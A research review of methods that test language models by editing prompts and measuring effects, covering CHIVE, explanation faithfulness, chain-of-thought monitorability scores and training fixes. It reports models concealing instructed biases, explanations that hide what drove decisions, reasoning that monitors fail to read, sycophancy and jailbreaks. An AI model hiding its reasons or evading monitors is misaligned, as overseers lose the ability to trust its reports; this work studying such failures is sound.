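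They also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject loans based on a given feature. When they told the model to hide the bias, the pipeline caught 34 of 40. In the six it missed, the filter misclassified the model's response as citing the feature. But the instructions were absolute ("always approve"), so these tests don't show how often the pipeline would find an effect of 3 points.

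The experiments took 3.9 million requests and cost $5,043, or about $97 per finding. Responses from the target models accounted for 70% of the cost, and writing the edited inputs for another 25%. Testing every feature on every input would have cost around $7,500, so stopping early saved about a third. For a new dataset with 1,000 inputs and 100 features, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate $80 to $200 for preparation, plus $10 to $350 for each target model.

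### Investigating one odd behaviour at a time

CHIVE, the pipeline that found the randomNum error, starts from a model's behaviour instead of a list of features. Karvonen and colleagues ran it mostly on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the evaluation runs, it samples 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each prompt with all its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses.

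This screening took the most manual work to set up. When given only written criteria, the screening model kept choosing dull behaviours of the same few kinds, so the researchers repeatedly revised the prompt and built a pool of 185 examples.

An agent based on the same model then runs 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, measures how the behaviour rate changed, and decides what to try next. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

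Some of the causes would be hard to guess. When one user asked for a light-hearted comedy, the model wrote a story of psychological decline. The trigger was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love". In another case, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included the instruction to respond with "NO other text", and the model invented a file name for a tool call. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. These examples are hand-picked, and in their blog post about the project, Karvonen and colleagues describe most of the behaviours as fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or unusual choices in short stories.

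As in the randomNum case, the yes/no question that defines the behaviour stays fixed during the experiments. Otherwise, the agent might respond to a disappointing result by rewording the question until some edit appeared to work. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the question, so the agent doesn't grade its own experiments. The question could still describe the behaviour unfairly, so the final judge also checks for that.

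### Thresholds in place of significance tests

Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop anything in between. This gap makes noise less likely to produce a wrong label. With 30 responses per version, an edit that really moves a rate from 65% to 35%, exactly the 30-point threshold, would be labelled true about 7% of the time and false about 11% of the time. With ten responses, which CHIVE uses for training data to save money, each label would occur about a quarter of the time.

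When the rate is near 50%, an edit with no effect would appear to have a 50-point effect in fewer than one in 5,000 experiments with 30 responses per version, but in about 4% of experiments with ten. Ten responses per version may be enough for training data, since a model can learn from many examples even if some labels are wrong, but they are a poor basis for trusting any one explanation.

CHIVE measures the original rate on the same responses that led it to select the behaviour, which makes some rates look too high. A behaviour with a true rate of 20% will reach the 30% minimum in about 13% of batches of 30, and in about 32% of batches of ten. New responses would tend to show a lower rate even if the prompt isn't edited. This effect alone can't produce a 50-point fall, but it can make a smaller fall large enough to pass the threshold. Drawing fresh responses to the original prompt before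 the first experiment would remove the problem.

In the reproducibility filter, another agent repeats each edit from its description. The description gives only the edit's purpose, such as changing an athlete into a musician, so the new wording will usually differ. The filter therefore removes claims that depend on one particular wording, as well as cases where almost any change alters the output, as when the output is the name of a character in a story. It also discards real effects of exact wording, which may be what someone debugging a prompt needs to find.

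For Gemma-3-27B, the 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Filtering out vague mechanisms and balancing true and false claims left 1,637. The reproducibility filter reduced this to 1,433, and removing edits that changed several things at once reduced it to 1,294. The largest target model, Qwen3.5-397B, had only 1,076 left, because more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause.

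### What an investigation costs

The prices below cover the calls to Claude Opus 4.6 but not the cost of running the target model, which Karvonen and colleagues hosted themselves.

| | Evaluation data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per version | 30 | 10 |
| Screening | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Experiments | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Judging | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total per investigation | $1.9 | $0.9 |
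| Investigations | 1,736 | 28,330 |
| Total cost | about $3,300 | about $26,000 |

Training investigations cost less because they use five to eight experiments instead of 10 to 15, and one judge's score instead of five. Karvonen and colleagues think one score would probably be enough for evaluation data too, which would save about $0.60 per investigation. They report that Qwen3.5-397B could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus.

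A cheaper investigator may choose worse experiments, but the measured effects are no less accurate, because they come from resampling the target model. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models a sequence of three numbers and asked them to discover the hidden rule behind it by proposing further sequences. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could refute it, which made them slower and less likely to find the rule. Instructions designed to counter this raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

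An investigator with the same habit would collect edits that support its explanation and overlook a rival one. CHIVE's instructions for evaluation data therefore require the agent to refute the main competing explanations as well as confirm its own. Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong and use only the measured effects for their evaluations.

### What each approach misses

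| | Search by Arcuschin and colleagues | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A dataset and a yes/no decision | Prompts of almost any kind |
| Tests each edit on | Hundreds or thousands of inputs, with one response per version | One prompt, with 10 or 30 responses per version |
| Reports | Average effects of 1.5 to 6 points | Effects of at least 50 points |
| Limits chance findings by | Significance tests corrected for the number of features | Large thresholds and repeated edits |
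| Cost | About $97 per finding | $0.9 to $1.9 per investigation |

The price differs mostly because the effect sizes differ. The number of responses a test needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting a 3-point effect takes nearly 300 times as many responses as detecting a 50-point effect.

Each method can easily miss what the other finds. Suppose a phrase moves the approval rate by 50 points in 2% of loan applications and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 1 point, which is too small for the dataset search to detect reliably, but CHIVE could find it if one of those applications was among its prompts. CHIVE would miss a preference for women that adds 3 points to the approval rate on every application. The preference also wouldn't look unexpected to a model reading 30 responses to one application.

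CHIVE is also unsuited to rare behaviours. It ignores any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, and even an edit that eliminates a behaviour occurring in 40% of responses falls short of the 50-point threshold. This matters for safety because a harmful action can be serious even if it happens once in a hundred runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the removal of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses, a test would need about 800 responses per version. The model that classifies the responses would also have to be extremely accurate, since a 1% false-positive rate would produce as many false cases as real ones.

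Both methods mainly test one feature at a time, so they can miss causes that work only together or that can replace each other. CHIVE's agent can change several things at once, but the final filter removes many such experiments from the evaluation data. As with ablation, the number of tests grows quickly when features are combined. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) examined three kinds of constraint on coding prompts (format, persona and urgency), and covering all 27 combinations on 164 problems with five models took 22,140 evaluations. Arcuschin and colleagues had 90 hiring features left after screening. These would form 4,005 pairs, and each pair needs four versions of every CV.

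A tester can use single-prompt investigations to suggest features, then run a paired test on new prompts to see how widely those features matter. CHIVE showed that "hooked" darkened one comedy. To find out whether the phrase has that effect in general, a tester could add it to several hundred other story requests and count how many stories become darker and how many become lighter.

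## Checking explanations against measured effects

A model will usually explain a decision if asked, and researchers can check the explanation against measured effects. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the features that affected the decision. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 responses, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

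Testers can score an explanation in two main ways. They can compare the features it names with the features that had an effect, or they can give it to an observer and see whether it helps the observer predict the model's behaviour on edited prompts.

### Comparing named features with measured effects

Matton and colleagues call their version *causal concept faithfulness*. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, with their current values and plausible alternatives. It assigns each concept to a category, such as behaviour or identity, and then rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time. The target model answers each version 50 times and explains each answer. Sampling this many responses matters because both answers and explanations vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing faithfulness tests for overlooking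 this variation.

The effect of a concept is the average, over its alternative values, of

KL divergence = Σ p(answer | edited question) × log [p(answer | edited question) / p(answer | original question)]

where the sum covers the possible answers. The divergence is zero if the edit doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. For the gender swap, with natural logarithms, it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The other half of the comparison is the *mention rate*, the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. For gender this was zero. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the effects of its concepts and their mention rates.

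Many questions have only a few concepts, and a correlation based on three points is very unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore analyse all the questions together with *Bayesian hierarchical models*, which improve each estimate using information from similar ones. They estimate effects with a multinomial logistic regression, which assumes that concepts in the same category tend to have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If identity has a large effect on most questions, a noisy estimate for one question moves towards that typical size. A second model estimates the correlations in a similar way. It puts effects and mention rates on a common scale, so that the slope of a line fitted to them equals the correlation, and estimates every question's slope together with an overall average, which is the dataset's score.

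In one test question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to decide which of them is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
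| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous, but they often chose the man who asked for help when the references to wealth were removed. The references had apparently made the models cautious, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. The explanations also left out a bias. Both models were more likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

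The correlation calculated directly from GPT-4o's three rows in the table is −0.50. Pooling in the hierarchical model moves it to −0.34, closer to GPT-4o's average for the dataset. Claude's three effects are the same to two decimal places, so they have almost no variation to correlate, and its score of 0.45 probably comes mostly from the other questions.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest both times, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude much. On social bias, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The patterns behind the scores are more useful. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid caution, so an employer might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite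 its lower score.

In one medical question, a young woman who refuses food has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude's choice of treatment more than removing any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned her mental state. At least 96% mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and a similar share mentioned her refusal of further treatment, which had an effect of 0.10.

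A high correlation can also hide serious problems. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and mention rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the score would be a perfect 1, although the explanations rarely mentioned any of the concepts. The score doesn't account for direction either, so an explanation that presents a candidate's age as an advantage gets full credit even if age counted against the candidate.

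The method can only check concepts on GPT-4o's list. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought on and found that an option's position in the prompt can affect the model's choice, an influence such a list could easily omit. Asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only four of 30.

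### Testing whether an explanation helps an observer

If a model claims that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to claim that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used such expectations to measure the *counterfactual simulatability* of free-form explanations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. *Precision* is the share of these implied answers that the model gave.

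On yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, then denied that pork belly is hard to find there. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. When Chen and colleagues forced models to justify an answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

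The precision of the explanations had almost no correlation with how plausible people rated them (0.01 to 0.02), while different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with each other. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because an observer might have predicted most of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have language models predict each answer with and without the explanation, and calculate

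normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This measure is the gain in accuracy from the explanations as a share of the largest possible gain. For Qwen 3 32B's explanations, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, or about 36%.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or income from a short description of a person. For six of the seven datasets, it did not edit the descriptions but paired each person with real people from the same data who differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which compared several ways of building the edited questions, also reports improvements for both people and language models.

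Most of this gain seems to come from reasoning that other models share, rather than from anything the model knows about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Average gains across model families ranged from 30% to 36% with their own explanations and from 28% to 33% with the replacements, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained. They interpret the difference, which is small but statistically solid, as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

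Explanations also reduced the observers' bias toward predicting a change. The five observer models predicted a change in 17–39% of cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12–20% when they had explanations. The two most accurate observers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. Their normalised gains were also lower, at about 24% compared with 33–36%, so an even more accurate observer might gain less still.

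For most models, between 6% and 9% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. For the smallest models, the share was as high as 15%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The percentages somewhat overstate the harm, because observers would have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanations.

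### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a hiring model relies equally on experience and gender and ignores hobbies, but its explanations always mention only experience. If the effects of experience, gender and hobbies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their correlation with the mention rates is 0.5, whatever prompts the model usually receives. The simulatability gain, however, depends on which edits the observer has to predict. An observer who trusts the explanation will predict well when experience changes and badly when gender changes, so the choice of edits can make the explanation look helpful or harmful.

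The gain also depends on what the observer already knows. An explanation that correctly attributes a diagnosis to chest pain would score well on the correlation but add little for an observer who already assumed that chest pain mattered.

The edited prompts also differ. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to cancer patients, one resulting case was a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model might react strongly to such a contradiction, and its original explanation could hardly have accounted for that reaction. But real people who differ in gender often differ in other ways too, so matched cases make it harder to show that gender alone changed a decision.

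Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of task. Both tests gave poor results on some questions about moral choices or social bias. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the average gain was 43% for diabetes but 6% for dilemmas about self-driving cars, where several models' explanations made predictions worse. On the social-bias questions that Matton and colleagues drew on, the gains for two models were 9.4% and 2.9%. These results don't show that models routinely hide their use of protected traits. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when education changed, but not when race, sex or age changed.

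Explanations also seem to help less with unusual behaviour in ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain behaviours that CHIVE had found, then gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. With the explanations, none of the observers predicted the effects of edits better than they had from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because predicting income from a table is very different from explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation.

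### Scoring how well a monitor can read the reasoning

Developers use similar experiments to test *monitors*, models that read another model's chain of thought to detect problems. In its system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI uses a suite of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Some of these tests use interventions, such as adding a patient's own guess at the diagnosis to a health question. Comparing the model's answers with and without the guess shows whether the guess affects them, and the monitor has to judge from the chain of thought whether the model used it.

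The score is the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of influenced responses and leaves 80% of uninfluenced ones unflagged scores 72%, while one that flags everything scores zero.

An effect is a difference between rates, so it is difficult to label individual responses as influenced. Suppose 40% of responses match the patient's guess when the prompt omits it, and 70% match when the prompt includes it. Up to 40 of every 70 matching responses could then have occurred without the guess, and a monitor that labels them uninfluenced may be right. OpenAI reduces this problem by filtering out cases where noise dominates. It calls the filter "cross-fit", which normally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that chance doesn't inflate the score.

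GPT-5.5 was about as easy to monitor as earlier GPT-5 models overall, but it did worse on two health tests. In one, the prompt included evidence pointing to the correct answer. The model sometimes considered that answer and rejected it, and the monitor wrongly reported that it had used the evidence. The score was still 96%. In the other, the prompt included the patient's guess at the diagnosis. The model's reasoning expressed caution about the guess, sometimes suggesting it might be a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. Yet the guess made the model more likely to give that diagnosis. OpenAI concludes that the model's reasoning had become less faithful, a problem that a better monitor may not fix.

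OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to quotations in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. A lower score alone doesn't show whether the monitor or the model's reasoning caused the drop, as the health tests for GPT-5.5 illustrate.

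### Tools that read a model's activations

Some researchers try to explain a decision from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three such tools help an observer predict the effects of edits:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activation at a given point in the text.
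- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into components, each with a short label.

The observer read a conversation and a claim from CHIVE that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five calls to one tool. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
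|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. With Opus as the observer, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and how much text each call covered. The change in AUROC from adding a tool ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight produced no improvement. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target model.

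The observers did use the autoencoder's descriptions. For the randomNum error, the description of a random integer "between min and max" helped the observer see that the parameter names caused the error. In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

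Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe the feature and the behaviour but almost never connect them. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they searched the autoencoder's output for an explicit statement of the cause and found one for only three. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what observers could already infer from the conversation. The output also made observers more inclined to predict no effect. This raised their accuracy from 74% to 81% when the edit didn't change the behaviour, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when it did.

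The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. The secret is easy to spot in those tests because it shows up in the activations but not in the prompt. In CHIVE's examples, the cause is already in the prompt among many other things, and the observer has to work out which of them mattered.

As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, these behaviours are simpler than the ones developers use the tools for. In system cards, developers use the tools to study behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer internal representation than a coding mistake or an odd story. The tools may also be better at detecting what a model believes than at predicting what it would do. For example, a reading might suggest that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check. But that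 is reassuring mainly if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim. I think these differences limit how far the result generalises, but they aren't evidence that the tools work better on harder cases.

Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and in at least 60% of attempts the models named the same cause among their first three guesses. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never produce new ideas, but they show why a test of the tools needs a comparison with someone who has only read the conversation.

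### When nobody can run the edit

These tests share the limitation that anyone who can run an edited prompt can measure its effect directly, without an explanation or a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe their evaluation as a proxy for cases where no clean edit exists. For instance, if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, there may be no single sentence to remove. The suspicion could come from the whole scenario, and rewriting the scenario to be more realistic would change many other things too.

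The proxy is useful only if explanations fail for similar reasons in both kinds of case. Some overlap is plausible because many of CHIVE's effects depend on how the model interprets its input, such as whether it takes an ambiguous sentence literally, and a suspicion of being tested is also an interpretation. But the models in these experiments mostly had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether faithfulness in such cases carries over to a model that is trying to hide its reasons, so a high score on heart disease or income is weak evidence about such a model.

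## Using measured effects as a training signal

A developer who finds that an applicant's religion changes a hiring model's decisions can train the model until religion no longer affects them. This approach suits features that should never count. The developer can also train the model to say when religion affected a decision, which is meant to change what the model says about its decisions but not the decisions themselves. This suits features that may legitimately count, such as an expert's opinion. A model can succeed at one goal and fail at the other. For example, it may still defer to every professor while openly saying that it does.

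### Training a model to ignore a feature

*Consistency training* uses the model's response to the counterfactual prompt as the target. Suppose a model answers C to an exam question but switches to B when the user adds "I think it's B". The developer keeps the response to the plain question and trains the model to give that response when the remark is present. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of biasing cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that cue, and by an average of 37% with kinds of cue not included in training.

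The developer doesn't need to know the right answer, so the data is easy to produce. But the model learns to repeat whatever it would have said without the cue, including its mistakes.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's refusals, so the counterfactual prompt is the bare request. Training on the model's own refusals of bare requests cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A second version trains the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the bare one. This version reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) about as much as the first and caused few extra refusals, but it stopped fewer jailbreaks.

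Developers can also apply this kind of training to the reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that ought to matter in an answer, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. They trained the reward model to prefer the better answer in each pair, and to treat pairs that differed mainly in irrelevant ways as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on synthetic contrasting pairs, which reduced how often the model disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% without hurting performance on RewardBench.

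A confounded edit does more damage in training than in an audit. If the edit deletes the accountant's whole line about the Muslim youth club, consistency training teaches the model to ignore her four years as treasurer along with her religion. Rewritten pairs carry a similar risk. If the rewriter also polishes every answer it improves, the reward model can learn to reward polish. Rewriting twice, as in RATE, would help here too.

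The harder problem is deciding what the model should ignore. Few people would object to removing the effect of religion on hiring. But a patient's guess at a diagnosis is evidence, though weak, and a model trained to give the same answer with and without it would ignore that evidence.

### Training the chain of thought to reveal a cue's influence

Counterfactual Simulation Training, the method for which Hase and Potts designed their twelve cues, rewards a chain of thought if it lets another model predict what the target model would have answered to a different prompt. It doesn't matter to the reward whether the target model used the cue, as long as its reasoning gives an accurate impression. Each round has five steps:

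1. Build pairs of prompts. In one version of the method, the original question contains a cue and the counterfactual prompt omits it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by turning "most" into "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture.
2. Run the target model on both prompts. It answers the counterfactual prompt once. It answers the original once if the pair is built on a cue, and 16 times if a model wrote the edit.
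3. Show a separate model, the *simulator*, the original question with the target model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the counterfactual prompt. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, shows whether the reasoning helped or misled.
4. If no sample of the reasoning is faithful, have the target model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
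5. Train the target model to write the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning.

With x as the prompt, r as the reasoning and y as the answer, the quantity that training minimises for each prompt is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The plus signs mark a faithful example and the minus signs mark an unfaithful one. R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term falls as the faithful example becomes more likely, and the second falls as the unfaithful one becomes less likely. Hase and Potts also train on some of the model's ordinary responses to the counterfactual prompts to keep its answers from drifting.

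One example comes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The writer ate a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and the prompt adds that the user thinks this was fine. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that taking the doughnut was a minor matter and agreed with the user, without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with the user anyway. The answer is as sycophantic as before, but the reasoning now cites the user's opinion as the reason for it.

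For cues, Hase and Potts score the simulator with the square root of the score that OpenAI uses for monitors, so it has to identify influenced answers without flagging the rest. They report that training gpt-oss-120b raised its score by about 35 points, with gains ranging from 31 to 48 across four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false alarm rate below 3%. Instructions alone helped much less. Even with a prompt that described the whole test, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points below the trained version.

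Hase and Potts compared the rewriting in step 4 with ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples eight responses and reinforces the faithful ones. Rewriting reached a score of 78 in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On the held-out cues, rewriting reached 81 and reinforcement learning levelled off around 67. Reinforcement learning also made the reasoning about a third longer. Reinforcement learning probably did worse because a model that almost never mentions a cue produces almost no faithful responses to reinforce.

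The gains were far smaller when a model wrote the edits. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, so the target model's answers had become more predictable but its reasoning hadn't become more informative. On the other two, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3.0. Nothing improved on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

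Cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for persuading cues, but only from 53 to 57 for dissuading cues. Hase and Potts point to language models' known trouble with negation. The result is still surprising, because with only two options, marking one as incorrect implies that the other is correct. A model that had learned to report hints in general should have handled both kinds of cue.

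The training did not transfer between the two kinds of edit either, so each needed its own. These results suggest that the model learned to recognise and report a particular kind of influence. This is useful if developers worry about that kind, such as deference to a user's opinion, and accuracy fell by only 1 or 2 points. However, it gives little reason to trust the model's reasoning about anything else.

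### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues wanted training data with more variety than planted cues, so they used the experiments from CHIVE. The model sees its own earlier conversation, followed by a question about an edit. For the randomNum error, the question is roughly whether renaming max and min would change the error's frequency by at least 30 points. The model learns to answer yes or no, and the correct answer comes from the measured rates.

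Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 questions based on investigations by Claude Opus 4.6. This leaves open whether it learned about itself or only learned Opus's judgement about which edits matter. Qwen3.5-397B therefore investigated its own behaviour, with no stronger model choosing the experiments, and was trained on 40,368 questions. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on conversations very different from the training prompts, generated by PETRI, an automated tool that puts models into risky scenarios. Both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but was not trained for the task.

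The trained models also improved at judging the effect of planted cues, which the training data hadn't targeted. Karvonen and colleagues selected cases where the model's answer agreed with the cue. In half of these cases, the model would have given the same answer without the cue. The researchers asked the model whether removing the cue would change its answer. The table gives the share of "yes" responses.

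| Target model | Who answers | User's opinion: cue mattered | User's opinion: cue didn't matter | Exam cue: cue mattered | Exam cue: cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| | Itself, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
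| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always identified the cue as the cause, and the larger one almost never did. After training, both could distinguish the cases to some extent, but the larger model still answered yes far too rarely. Its AUROC was better than these answers suggest, because AUROC depends only on whether the model gives a higher probability of yes to the cases where yes is correct. A developer could correct the bias by using a small set of cases with known answers to choose a new probability cut-off for yes.

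Someone still has to name the edit before the model can judge it. An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could suggest a cause nobody had suspected, and Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write these. The larger model's accuracy at blaming planted cues in the right cases rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model mostly learned to blame the cue whether or not it had mattered. It blamed the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't. In new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong.

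Training can also make its own labels inaccurate, because it changes the model they describe. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty when the smaller model's ordinary responses moved away from the original model's. Its behaviour on normal prompts then hardly changed, and it predicted the effects of edits as well as it did without the penalty. A developer could therefore add this training after the rest of the model's training is complete, with little risk of changing how the model behaves in use.

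### A separate role for reporting

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third role to the conversation, an *observer* that does the reporting. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can read everything the assistant read and wrote, but its answers never enter the assistant's context. Because the roles are separate, training can reward the observer purely for accuracy while the assistant keeps its usual role.

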